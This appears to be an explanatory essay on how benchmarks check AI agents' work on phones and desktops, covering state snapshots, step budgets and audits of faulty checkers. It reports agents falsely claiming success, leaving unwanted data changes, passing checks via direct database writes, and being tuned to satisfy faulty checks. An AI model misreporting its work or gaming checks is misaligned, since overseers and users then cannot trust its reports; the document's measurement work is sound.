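A state check also doesn't show whether the agent pestered the user. Kong and colleagues therefore calculate a separate score for the quality of the interaction. Let s be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't, and let c be the number of questions it asked. The score for one task is:

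q = s / c, or 0 if the agent asked nothing

The overall score is:

interaction quality = (sum of q over the tasks with missing details) / (number of those tasks + number of other tasks in which the agent asked anything)

An agent that succeeds after one question scores 1, and one that needs three questions scores 1/3. Asking a question when the instructions are already complete also lowers the score. The formula is a little crude, because an agent that needs two separate details loses half its credit if it asks for them one at a time. GPT-5 had the highest score, 0.40.

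The simulated user adds another language model to the run, even when ordinary code makes the final check. That model could misunderstand a reasonable question or reveal too much. *iPrefBench* (2026), which adds a simulated user to the iOSWorld apps, instructs it to answer only what the agent asks. Otherwise, it might mention a preference that the agent should have known to ask about.

### Work that takes hours

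*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) applies state checks to desktop work that takes a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one of the 108 tasks, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a PDF guide, find amounts in receipts, match them with bank charges and emails, and recover an employee's details from an earlier report. A new email arrives during the work and changes what the claim should contain. The agent also has to ask a simulated user about one inconsistency.

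The benchmark runs its own versions of 31 websites, including an email service and a bank, so the checker can read the results. The checker tests the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, which the agent can meet in any order. For the expense claim, a checkpoint might test one amount, one attached document or whether the agent submitted the form.

Each task gets a partial score for the checkpoints the agent met and a binary score that counts only complete tasks. In the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, completing 20.6% of tasks with an average partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, with an average partial score of 49.5%. The strongest agents scored 79% to 83% on the original OSWorld.

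Assuming every complete task has a partial score of 100%, Opus 4.8's incomplete tasks had an average partial score of about 43%. Most of its partial credit therefore came from tasks it didn't finish. A claim with nine correct fields and the wrong amount may be useless to the employee who has to submit it.

A binary score is also very hard to earn on long tasks. An agent that passed each of 27 independent checkpoints 95% of the time would pass all of them in only 25% of runs. Real checkpoints aren't independent, since one early mistake can cause several to fail, but the calculation helps explain why completion falls with length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

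Some results require judgment, such as whether an email is appropriate or an edited image meets the request. For these, a model judge answers a list of yes-or-no questions. Its answers determine 11.53% of the total score and no more than half the score on any task. Before accepting a set of questions, the researchers tested it on correct results and wrong results that looked similar.

Even concrete checkpoints can miss part of the request. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of an agent that must find the shortest walking route. If the checker tests only the places along the way, a driving route through them would pass. To find such gaps, two people complete each task independently, and the researchers run several agents to look for unanticipated solutions.

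Small differences in scores between studies could come from the judge or the simulated user as well as the agent. The published results use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both judge and simulated user, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used Qwen 3.7-Plus in both roles to test an agent running on the same model. A judge may share blind spots with an agent that runs on the same model.

### Which checks suit which tasks

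| Type of task | Check available | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Change stored on the phone | Read the database, file or setting | Changes outside the records that the checker reads |
| Unsaved form or running stopwatch | Read the UI tree when the agent stops | The result, if the agent has left the screen |
| Question about planted data | Compare the reply with a computed answer | Whether the agent found the answer or guessed it |
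| Change plus an answer | Require both checks to pass | The same gaps as for each check alone |
| Impossible request | Look for a failure report and test for invented results | Whether the explanation is right, unless a judge or fixed list of reasons covers it |
| Request with a missing detail | Provide a simulated user, then check the end state | Whether the agent asked or guessed, if few values are plausible |
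| Online service, on the evaluator's own server or in a replica | Read the server or replica database | Behaviour that differs in the commercial app |
| Online service, in the real app | Match screen text and use a model judge | Whether the server accepted the change, and tasks too risky to run |
| Hours of work across several apps | Test many checkpoints, with a model judge for open-ended parts | Requirements and qualities that no checkpoint covers |

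## Unwanted changes and the route to the result

A checker that reads only the requested record can miss damage when a task adds data, as well as when it deletes data. Suppose the task is to add Omar Reyes to the contacts app with the number 555-0177. The agent opens an existing contact by mistake, deletes it while trying to go back, and then adds Omar correctly. A query for Omar's name and number finds a matching row, so the run passes even though the user has lost a contact.

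### Comparing the data before and after

The stricter expense check compared the final rows with a saved copy, and the same method works for several tables at once. In this invented example, the app keeps its contacts in one table and the time it was last opened in another:

| Table | Row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 1 | Jane Miller, 555-0142 | Jane Miller, 555-0142 |
| Contacts | 2 | Jane Moore, 555-0163 | (missing) |
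| Contacts | 3 | Li Wei, 555-0118 | Li Wei, 555-0118 |
| Contacts | 4 | (none) | Omar Reyes, 555-0177 |
| App info | Last opened | 15:20:00 | 15:34:12 |

The checker then works as follows:

1. Once the setup has finished, it saves a snapshot of both tables, with three contacts and one time.
2. When the agent stops, it saves a second snapshot.
3. It computes the difference, which here consists of three changes: row 2 is gone, row 4 is new, and the time is different.
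4. It subtracts the changes that the task requires or permits. The task requires one new contact with Omar's name and number, and it permits a new "last opened" time.
5. It fails the run if a required change is missing or if any other change remains. The deletion of Jane Moore remains, so this run fails.

Let D be the set of changes found, R the required ones and P the permitted ones. A run passes if

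R ⊆ D and D ∖ (R ∪ P) = ∅

The first condition is the ordinary check that the requested result exists. The second catches the damage.

The comparison should ignore the new contact's row number. If the agent had saved Omar with a typo, deleted the entry and started again, the app might have numbered the final entry 5, which makes no difference to the user. Row numbers matter more for existing contacts. An agent that deletes Jane Moore and retypes her details restores the text, but the app may have lost a photo linked to the old row.

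### Harmless background changes

Apps and Android also change data on their own when they update counters, refresh caches, synchronise with servers and receive messages. Without a list of permitted changes, many correct runs would fail. Comparing whole database files byte by byte would cause even more false alarms, because two files can hold the same records and still differ in their bytes.

An evaluator can find many of these changes by leaving a prepared phone idle for as long as a typical run and comparing snapshots from before and after. Repeating the comparison with a person carefully doing the task also shows the side effects of normal app use.

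Each exemption creates a blind spot, so it should be narrow. If the evaluator exempted the entire "App info" table because of the "last opened" time, the checker would miss an agent that changed a backup setting in the same table. It is safer to exempt only that value and require the new time to fall within the run.

The comparison also covers only the data in the snapshots. If the agent texted Jane by mistake while adding Omar, comparing the contacts database would not reveal it. Including more apps in the snapshots catches more damage but also adds more background changes that the check must exempt.

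Trivedi, Khot and colleagues used this idea in AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark for coding agents. Its tests check that a run made the expected changes to the apps' databases and no unexpected ones, which the paper calls collateral damage. AppWorld's agents use programming interfaces to simulated apps instead of a phone screen. Gu and colleagues note that there are 457 of these interfaces, all written by hand. Because the apps are simulated, the evaluator controls all the data and should have fewer background changes to deal with than on a real phone.

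### What a failed run leaves behind

An agent that gives up halfway through a form may leave a partly edited record that somebody has to find and repair. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 28 Windows tasks, many of them in medical and business software. Seventeen tasks change stored data, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records. The other 11 involve looking something up, opening a program or doing a simple calculation.

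Each run starts in a fresh virtual machine. The benchmark saves the relevant state before and after the run, including lists of files, fingerprints of their contents and, for some tasks, database rows. Each task has its own list of permitted and forbidden changes. A successful run must make the intended change and no unexpected ones, while a failed run must normally leave the monitored state unchanged.

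The benchmark records the agent's report separately from the result of its own state check, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows how many runs had each outcome when experts wrote the instructions, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Reported success, valid result | Failed, state acceptable | Reported success, invalid result | Failed, unwanted changes |
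|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Reintjes and colleagues define *atomicity* as the share of runs in the first two columns. The word comes from databases, where an atomic operation either happens completely or not at all. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on this measure but completed only one task, so atomicity is informative only alongside the completion rate.

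Of the 168 runs, 24 ended with an invalid result or unwanted changes. The agent reported success in 19 of them, so inspecting only the reported failures would have missed most of the problems. In one of these runs, the agent reported adding a patient and returned a plausible record, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890.

Not all 24 runs damaged data. Returning the wrong patient number for a lookup also counts as an invalid success, even if nothing on the computer changed. The benchmark could have missed some damage, because it compares only the state it monitors. Each agent attempted each task once, so a difference of one or two runs between agents means little.

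An agent might add the right patient but run out of time before reporting it. If the task requires an unchanged database after a failure, this run counts as a failure with unwanted changes. Counting it this way makes sense, even if it seems harsh, because a clinic that trusted the failure report and repeated the task could end up with a duplicate patient.

Completion and safety can also change independently. When the researchers replaced the expert instructions with ones a model had written from screen recordings, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 tasks instead of 22, but the number of its runs with invalid results or unwanted changes stayed at three.

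### What the end state can't show

Two snapshots can miss anything the agent did and then undid. An agent could text Jane's message to a stranger, delete that conversation, and then text Jane. The stored messages might look correct even though the stranger received the text. The end state also may not show whether the agent opened private emails it didn't need, or whether it asked permission before it paid. To check such requirements, an evaluator needs a record of the run, such as its actions, screens or logs.

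In *ProBench*, Yang, Wang and colleagues study tasks where the decisive evidence appears in the middle of a run. Their main example is a request to buy the cheapest wireless mouse. One agent sorts the results by price and chooses the first, while another picks a mouse at random. Both finish on a purchase page for a wireless mouse, so an evaluator who sees only the last screen would pass both.

The benchmark has 217 tasks in 34 widely used apps. The final screen is enough to judge 149 of them, and the other 68 also need evidence from earlier in the run. The benchmark can collect this evidence in two ways:

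- After each tap, a program searches the UI tree for the smallest clickable element that contains the tapped point, and records its label. If the element has no label, the program uses its internal name and the labels of the elements inside it.
- A model compares the screenshots from before and after the tap and describes what the agent did.

A model judge then reads the list of actions and looks at the final screenshot. Judged against human verdicts, it was correct on 96.0% of the tasks that need only the final screen. On the other tasks, it was correct 89.7% of the time with the UI-tree labels and 94.1% with the model's descriptions.

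The best agent tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 45.6% of the first group and 27.9% of the second. The gap doesn't show how often judging by the last screen gives a wrong verdict, because the second group may be harder.

In the mouse example, sorting by price is only indirect evidence that the agent ordered the cheapest mouse. An evaluator who could read the shop's product database could check the order directly, however the agent found the mouse. A check that requires sorting could also fail an agent that read every listing and chose correctly. But the evaluator usually can't read a commercial shop's database, so the tap on "sort by price" may be the best evidence available. If the user says "ask me before you pay", the order of events is part of the request, so even an evaluator who can read the database needs a record of the run.

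### Results reached without the screen

AndroidWorld's checkers generally don't test how the agent reached the result, so an agent can pass a task that asks it to add an expense by writing the expense directly into the app's database. Researchers disagree about whether this should count as a pass.

Gu and colleagues argue that a result reached through the command line should count, because the command line is a legitimate way to operate a phone and often a more efficient one. Their example agent needs seven steps on the screen to delete a named video, but only three commands: list the folder, delete the file and list the folder again. They found command-line solutions for 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, with an average of 3.7 steps, and rejected any solution that took the answer from the checker's code. The other 13 tasks involve things like drawing, taking photos or reading a receipt from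 an image.

Ying and colleagues don't count successes that depend on adb, because an agent that ordinary users install as an app has no adb access. They report that some of their competitors' published successes rely on adb and on writing to private databases with root access. In their own tests, however, adb gave no visible advantage. The open-source agent Artemis scored 76.5% in one trial with adb and averaged 77.6% over three trials without it.

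Direct access also carries risks. In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026), a model writes small programs that can use root access to read and edit app data. The model's instructions require these programs to treat a database and its write-ahead log as one unit, and to preserve the file's owner and access permissions. Without these precautions, an app could lose recent changes or be unable to open its database.

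Whether a direct write to the database gives users what they asked for depends on the task. In a simple expense app, the database row is the expense, but in a messaging app, the row is only a record that the phone sent something. An agent with root access could insert a row with Jane's number and "I'll be there", and a check that only looks for this row would pass even though Jane received nothing. Saving an event in a calendar app may also schedule a reminder, which a direct write could skip.

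Counting direct writes is therefore reasonable when the stored record is the whole result. Otherwise, the checker also needs to test for the effects the app would normally produce. Reporting scores separately for agents with and without direct access would still be useful.

### How many steps an agent may use

AndroidWorld sets each task's step budget at ten times a complexity rating, and the median budget is 12. Many of the highest published scores come from runs with much looser step limits.

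*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) presents Minitap, a system of five cooperating LLM agents. AndroidWorld's step budget never stopped Minitap, because the benchmark's software counted the whole run as one step. Minitap had its own limits of 30 minutes and 400 internal steps. An early version succeeded in 193 of 232 runs (83.2%), but in 35 of those it performed more taps, swipes and other device actions than the official budget allows. Counting those 35 runs as failures would lower its score to 68.1%.

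Midscene's developers allowed up to 120 planning cycles per task. Midscene's *AndroidWorld Benchmark 测试报告*, a Chinese-language test report, gives a first-attempt score of 93.10%. Ying and colleagues measured 59.1% under the official budget. The budget may not explain the whole difference, because the tests used different models and Midscene's developers adjusted a few checks. According to the English version, *AndroidWorld Benchmark Report*, they also thickened the brush strokes in a drawing task so that the required colours would reliably appear in the final image.

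One argument for the official budget is that it puts all agents under the same limit. Another is that extra steps take time and money and give an agent more chances to change something by accident.

The case for a higher step limit is that users mostly care whether the agent finishes the job. A low limit can also discourage careful work, because opening a saved record to check it uses up steps. Papers also define a step differently. Favreau and colleagues count each device action as a step, whereas *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) counts each decision by the model as one step, even if it leads to several taps.

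Zhang measured the effect of the rules by scoring the same runs twice. His own agent, ScopeAct, uses a large model for planning and a smaller one to choose most actions. Each agent attempted every task with three seeds, or 348 runs in total. The extended rules allowed up to 100 actions and 30 minutes per task. For the official score, Zhang counted only successes that passed the original checks and fell within AndroidWorld's limit.

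| Agent | Extended rules | Official rules |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeAct | 96.3% | 81.0% |
| Minitap | 92.8% | 77.6% |
| MobileWorld's agent | 91.4% | 62.9% |
| M3A | 88.8% | 79.3% |

The rules also affect the ranking. MobileWorld's agent came third of 11 under the extended rules and seventh under the official ones.

Most of ScopeAct's drop comes from the action limit. ScopeAct passed 335 runs under the extended rules, six of them only because Zhang had corrected some of the checks. Subtracting those six and the 47 that the action limit removed leaves 282. The limit accounts for 13.5 of the 15.2 points lost, and the corrected checks for 1.7.

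The official score may be slightly too low, because Zhang applied the limit after the runs had ended, and an agent working under it from the start might have skipped optional steps. The budgets also don't seem to match the tasks' difficulty very well. Under the official rules, ScopeAct passed 71.9% of the tasks labelled hard but only 66.7% of the medium ones.

### AndroidWorld scores in late 2026

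Favreau and colleagues report that on November 9, 2026, five agents each had a score of 100% from a single trial on AndroidWorld's public leaderboard. According to a note on the leaderboard, one of the five uses models trained on AndroidWorld tasks.

The final version of Minitap averaged 98.0% over three runs of every task, with the original checks but its own time and step limits. It passed 109 of the 116 tasks in all three runs. The "100%" in the paper's subtitle is the share of tasks solved in at least one of the three runs. Favreau and colleagues used new seeds for these runs, but they had developed the agent over 27 rounds on other versions of the same tasks, so its score may overstate how well it would do in unfamiliar apps.

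Scores under the official step budget are lower. Coati averaged 86.5% and ScopeAct 81.0%, compared with 80.0% for people.

The best agent in Rawles and colleagues' original paper, M3A with GPT-4 Turbo, scored 30.6%. In Zhang's tests, M3A with GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.3% under the official rules. The agent's basic design was the same, so most of this gain probably comes from the newer model.

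## How often checkers themselves are wrong

When agents score above 90%, a few wrong verdicts can change which one ranks first. In Zhang's tests, correcting five of AndroidWorld's checks gave his agent ScopeAct six more successes in 348 runs and its rival Minitap 12 more. Researchers usually find such errors by comparing recorded runs with the checker's verdicts. Most of this work covers desktops and websites.

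### A second look at 150 failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. OSWorld accounted for 57, and the rest came from four web benchmarks: WebArena, which hosts its own shop, forum and other sites; VisualWebArena, whose tasks also involve images; WorkArena, which covers business software; and AssistantBench, which consists of questions about the open web.

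GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each read all 150 runs, including the screenshots, and classified each run as a genuine failure, a checker false negative, a broken task or an unclear case. They also named a cause for each genuine failure. The models disagreed about the verdict or the cause on 74 runs. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs and another 30 without seeing the models' labels or each other's.

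The table gives the final counts. The 95% confidence intervals for the individual benchmarks are calculated from the counts.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Checker false negatives | 95% interval | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 7.3%–25.3% | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 9.7%–41.9% | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 4.5%–32.1% | 0 | 2 |
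| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0%–13.8% | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 0%–14.3% | 5 | 2 |
| **All** | **150** | **16 (10.7%)** | **6.7%–16.6%** | **7 (4.7%)** | **5** |

Adding the false negatives and the broken tasks, 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong, or 15.3%, with an interval of 10.4% to 22.0%.

The kind of error depended on the benchmark. OSWorld's state checks missed valid alternative solutions, while WebArena's text matching rejected acceptable answers. AssistantBench had no false negatives, but five of its tasks had broken on the live web. In one, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another.

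The audit found nothing wrong with WorkArena's checks, which read records in the business software. This is encouraging for state checking, but 24 runs are too few to show that these checks are more accurate than OSWorld's, since the two intervals overlap.

The intervals also don't account for how often the annotators disagreed, which is a large source of uncertainty. Kappa measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Kappa between the two models was 0.71 on verdicts across all 150 runs. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, it was 0.59 between the two human groups and only 0.19 to 0.32 between a human group and a model. Claude Sonnet found eight wrong verdicts among those 104 runs, GPT-5.5 and one human group found 14 each, and the other human group found 21.

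Dong and colleagues point out that these runs were harder than average because they included every run on which the models disagreed. But most of those disagreements were about why the agent had failed, and the models gave different verdicts on only about 11 of the 150 runs.

Reviewers also found fewer checker errors without screenshots. GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. An audit that used only text logs would probably have made the checkers look more accurate than they were.

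The sample also contains no phone runs and no passes.

### OSWorld-Verified, checked by hand

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed complete sets of runs on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. They needed reliable verdicts to test their model judge, which can interact with the computer after a run.

A first review covered every run that the benchmark's scripts had passed and found no false positives. Two researchers then reviewed the runs that the scripts had failed. For the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, one researcher judged that 37 of these runs had succeeded, and the other judged that 35 had. They agreed on 34.

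The scripts passed 55.9% of this agent's runs on 361 tasks and failed about 159. About 21% of those failure verdicts were wrong, and correcting them raises the agent's score to about 65%. In the few cases where the two reviewers disagreed, the script's verdict stood.

Cui and colleagues describe three causes, with an example of each:

- The script expected one way of doing the task. An agent that had to change Chrome's language to Korean did it with shell commands instead of the menus, and the script failed the run.
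- The script's list of acceptable answers was incomplete. An agent had to recognise a mountain in a photo and name the file after it. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the list had only variants such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".
- The request was ambiguous. An agent had to add a column to a table that occupied columns A and B. It used column D, and the script looked only at column C.

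The Chrome example shows that a state check may not work for every route, because two routes can give the user the same result and still leave different data behind. The column example is more debatable, since many people would call a table with an empty column in the middle a mistake. The 34 therefore probably include some judgement calls. The reviewers also had a stake in the outcome, because their judge looks more accurate when the scripts are wrong.

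The 21% is within the 7% to 25% interval from the other audit's 57 OSWorld runs, but it doesn't apply to every agent. Cui and colleagues also tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker model, which passed 22.4% of the tasks and failed about 280. They don't state how many of those failures the checker marked wrongly, but the accuracy figures for the judges they compared imply between 21 and 30, or 8% to 11%.

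The scripts rejected about 14% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's successful runs and between 21% and 27% of those by UI-TARS, the weaker agent. But UI-TARS had so many real failures that wrong verdicts made up a smaller part of its total than of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

### Five faulty checks in AndroidWorld

The best evidence for phones comes from Zhang, who found five AndroidWorld tasks whose checks reject valid results. Two of the five tasks are versions of the same brightness task.

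| Task | What the official check looks for | Valid result that it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Copy several expenses from a text file into the expense app | Notes without the word "Reimbursable" at the end | Notes copied exactly as they appear in the file |
| Merge several notes in Markor | A file name with no extension | The same name with ".md", which Markor adds by default |
| Record audio under a given file name | The requested name, which already ends in ".m4a", with a second ".m4a" | A file with exactly the requested name |
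| Set the brightness to maximum (two versions) | A stored value of 255 | Values from 249 to 254, which the settings app also displays as 100% |

Zhang's corrected checker passes a run if either the official check or his replacement accepts it, so the correction can only raise a score. Each agent attempted the five tasks with three seeds, for 15 runs per agent. The correction changed between 0 and 12 of each agent's runs from fail to pass, with Minitap at 12.

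The brightness correction is relevant to Coati's slider error, which Ying and colleagues counted as the agent's mistake. The settings app displays at most 100%, and a user who saw that number would have no reason to complain. Whether the run failed depends on whether "maximum" means the largest stored value or the largest displayed one, which is unclear from the request.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compiled a longer list in *MAPLE* while testing their own phone agent. They flagged 13 of the 116 tasks and classified four of those as false negatives. Two are the expense and merging tasks that Zhang also found. The third is a note-editing task whose check requires blank lines at the end of the text. The fourth is really a broken task, because it can require the agent to delete recipes with an ingredient that no recipe in the app contains, such as black garlic.

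In three of the other nine, the app or the emulator tends to hang. In the remaining six, the agent has to do something tedious, such as opening every song in a playlist to add up the durations, and runs out of steps. A verdict of "failed" is correct for those six, even if the step limit is unreasonable.

Leaving out all 13 tasks that Wang and colleagues removed raised the MAPLE agent's score from 76.7% (89 of 116 tasks) to 84.5% (87 of 103). This seems too generous. The agent had passed two of the removed tasks. A competing agent, K², also scored 76.7% on the full set, but it had passed none of the 13, so removing them raised its score to 86.4% and put it about two points ahead of MAPLE.

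The final version of Minitap solved each of the 13 tasks at least once with the official checks, so none of them is impossible. The faulty checks therefore accept some end states and reject others that are just as good.

An agent can learn which results the checkers accept. The final version of Minitap failed only about seven of its 348 runs, and at most one per task, so it passed at least ten of its 15 runs on Zhang's five tasks. In Zhang's tests, Minitap had passed at most three of the five tasks by the official checks. The models and seeds differed, but the developers had also added special rules for file names with extensions and for records copied from a source file, which are the details agents get wrong in three of the five tasks.

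Ambiguous requests can reward the same sort of learning. According to Favreau and colleagues, one calendar task about the first event "after" a given time can be solved only if "after" includes an event that starts at exactly that time. Their agent has a general rule to include items that fall exactly on a limit unless the request says "strictly". An agent that excluded the event, as many people would, would fail the task.

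### Correcting a score

Let M be the measured success rate and w the share of recorded failures that were really successes. If every recorded pass is right, the corrected rate is:

corrected rate = M + w(1 − M)

Suppose an agent passes 70% of its runs, and the checker wrongly failed 14% of the rest, the same share as in the OSWorld sample (8 of 57). The corrected pass rate is 70% + 0.14 × 30% = 74.2%. The interval for 8 of 57 is 7.3% to 25.3%, so the corrected rate could be between 72.2% and 77.6%. That range is wider than many gaps between neighbouring agents on a leaderboard.

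Broken tasks need different treatment because nobody succeeded at them. The simplest approach is to remove them for every agent. In the OSWorld sample, 2 of 57 failures came from broken tasks, which would be about 1 in 100 of this agent's runs. Removing those runs from the total raises the corrected rate from 74.2% to 75.0%.

Removing a task is straightforward when its fault is permanent, as with the battery reading on a computer that had no battery data. A CAPTCHA may block one agent but not the next, so repeating the blocked runs would be fairer than deleting the task, particularly if some agents have already passed it.

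Applying the same w to every agent shrinks the gaps between them, by 14% in this example, but can't change their order. Finding out whether the ranking is right requires checking each agent's runs. In Zhang's extended tests, ScopeAct led Minitap by 18 runs with the official checks and by 12 with the corrected ones. A uniform 14% correction would have left the lead at 15 or 16.

### Why the errors matter more near 100%

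In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, the checks for four tasks reject every correct result, and the other 96 checks make no errors. Agents are as likely to succeed at those four tasks as at the rest.

| True success rate | Measured success rate | Share of recorded failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.8% | 2% |
| 60% | 57.6% | 6% |
| 90% | 86.4% | 26% |
| 98% | 94.1% | 66% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 100% |

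Wrong verdicts rise only from about one to four as real failures fall from 70 to none. Faulty checks that hardly affect a weak agent's score can therefore account for most of the failures recorded for a strong agent.

On AndroidWorld, too, faults attributed to the benchmark made up a larger share of the stronger agent's recorded failures. Favreau and colleagues classified the failures of a simple single-agent system that passed 41.7% of its runs on 90 of the tasks. They attributed six of its 105 failures (about 6%) to the environment or the evaluator. ScopeAct passed 94.5% of its runs when Zhang ignored the official step limit. The official checks recorded 19 failures, six of them (about 32%) in error. The comparison is rough because the first figure includes emulator faults and the second covers only the five checks that Zhang corrected. Nobody has published a full review of ScopeAct's other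 13 failures.

This is also why a correction measured on one agent doesn't carry over to a better one. Applying a 14% correction to ScopeAct's 19 failures would have changed fewer than three of them to passes, when at least six should have been changed.

Developers who work on an agent's last few failures can end up satisfying a faulty check. For example, teaching an agent to leave off a file extension raises its AndroidWorld score but doesn't help users, most of whom would be happy with ".md".

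### Passes that should have been failures

The errors so far make agents look worse than they are. Loose checks do the opposite. If v is the share of recorded passes that are wrong, the corrected rate becomes:

corrected rate = M(1 − v) + w(1 − M)

For the agent measured at 70%, strict checks lowered the success rate by 4.2 points. If 6% of its passes were also wrong, the two errors would cancel. At a measured rate of 90%, with w still at 14%, only 1.6% of passes would need to be wrong for the errors to cancel. Wrong passes therefore matter more as the measured success rate rises.

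Of the reviews described here, only the one by Cui and colleagues covered every pass, and they found no errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about 202 passes, and zero errors in 202 is compatible with a true error rate of up to almost 2%. They reviewed recorded runs, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that even people find it hard to judge success on some tasks from screenshots, because the evidence is in files or settings. A reviewer might not notice that an agent had also deleted something off screen.

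Other evidence suggests that loose checks are common. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the official checkers of six benchmarks on deliberately wrong results. None of the six is a phone benchmark, but several of their checkers read stored state much as phone checkers do.

In τ²-bench, agents handle customer-service requests and a checker compares the final database with the correct one. For each of 146 airline and banking tasks, researchers took the correct sequence of actions and removed one step or slightly changed one value. On 33 tasks, the checker accepted at least one of these near misses. For those tasks, it rejected an average of only 53% of the near misses.

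On another 24 tasks, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the comparison. Of these tasks, 23 had no other check. An agent that did nothing on every task would score about 16% on the whole set.

The same researchers examined checkers for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work. One model looked for faults in the code, and a second tried to refute what the first found. Of the 158 suspected faults that survived, 91 made the check too lenient and 29 made it too strict. The rest were missing checks, crashes and inconsistencies. Many suspected faults remain unconfirmed, but running actual examples confirmed at least one fault in 27 of the 82 tasks. One checker compared five totals for a set of transactions and gave full marks when every transaction belonged to "unknown customer". Another passed a medical survival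 analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times.

These results seem to conflict with the human audits because the two methods measure different things. Reviewing failed runs can only reveal checks that are too strict, while constructing wrong results mostly reveals checks that are too loose. The second method also shows which errors a checker would accept, but not how often agents make them. A checker that ignores customer names causes no scoring errors until an agent gets a name wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tried harmless variations of the correct solution on τ²-bench, and the checker accepted all of them. But the variations were mild, such as one extra lookup, and real agents take more unusual routes.

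Some phone checkers are too strict, like the AndroidWorld checks in the table above, and others are too loose, like the command-line check for cheap expenses described earlier. No one has published an audit of how many AndroidWorld passes involve damage that a loose check missed.

People review passes less often than failures because they have less incentive to. A developer will investigate and complain if a checker marks a completed task as failed, but nobody has the same incentive when it marks a botched task as passed. A good agent also has more passes than failures, and each pass takes as long to review as a failure. As a result, the published corrections to AndroidWorld all raise scores. I would be surprised if the errors themselves were so one-sided.

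### Whether self-reports look better as a result

Some false completions in published counts are checker false negatives. Coati failed the brightness task in all three of its audited trials. If it claimed completion each time and the stored value was at least 249, three of its 16 false claims were correct by Zhang's standard, and its rate of false claims would fall from 5.4% to 4.3%.

The effect could be larger in the single trial without the audit. Zhang found that about a third of ScopeAct's failures were checker errors. If the same share of Coati's nine false claims in this trial were checker errors, its true success rate would have been about 92%. The checker's figure of 89.7% would then be 2.6 points too low, and Coati's own figure of 96.6% would be 4.3 points too high. For a strong agent on fairly short tasks, the two errors can therefore be similar in size, and a gap of a few points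 between the agent's claims and the checker's verdicts is weak evidence against the agent.

Checker errors can't explain the larger gaps between the success rates agents report and the rates checkers find. ParaGUI, the desktop system with several workers, failed 125 of 233 tasks according to the checker, but reported success on 111 of those. Suppose the checker was wrong about 25 of the failures, or one in five, and the agent had reported success on all 25. The agent's true success rate would then be 57%, so the checker's rate would be 11 points too low and the agent's reported rate 37 points too high. At least 86 of the agent's success reports would still be false.

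Self-reports also distort comparisons more than faulty checks do. In the simulated house, relying on Claude Sonnet 4's reports would have overstated its score by about 67 points. Across the 11 agents in Zhang's tests, the five faulty checks changed scores by at most 3.4 points. A faulty check is also code, so someone can find it and correct it for every agent at once.

An agent's reports can still help find checker errors. When the agent reports success but the checker marks the run as failed, one of them is wrong, and a strong agent may produce only a dozen such runs to read. When the agent wrongly reports success and a loose check passes the run, there is no mismatch to flag the error. Finding these cases requires reviewing passed runs or testing the checker on results known to be wrong.

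## How checkers are written and tested

An evaluator can catch many checker errors before running any agent by preparing a few end states by hand, deciding the correct verdict for each, and comparing it with the checker's output.

### A worked example: moving a file

Suppose the request is "Move receipt.pdf from Downloads to Documents". First, the evaluator turns the sentence into conditions. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a language model does this for computer and Android tasks, and its instructions would suit a human author too. Each condition must be concrete enough to verify, words such as "all" and "each" count literally, and every condition describes the device after the run, whatever steps the agent took. The move task has three conditions:

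- Documents contains receipt.pdf with its original contents.
- Downloads no longer contains receipt.pdf.
- All other files are the same as before.

The sentence doesn't state the third condition, but a user who asks an agent to move one file expects the others to stay as they are.

Next, the evaluator decides which variants to accept. The agent might use the file manager's "move" command, or copy the file and delete the original. The copy may have a new modification date, which is fine because the request doesn't mention dates. The decision is harder if Documents already contains a different file called receipt.pdf. The file manager might then save the new one as "receipt (1).pdf", and reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts. The easiest solution is to set up the test so that Documents has no file with that name at the start.

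It helps to settle such cases before seeing any results, because an evaluator may be tempted to loosen the rules after a favourite agent fails. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan phone tasks, assigns every task its checker before testing any model.

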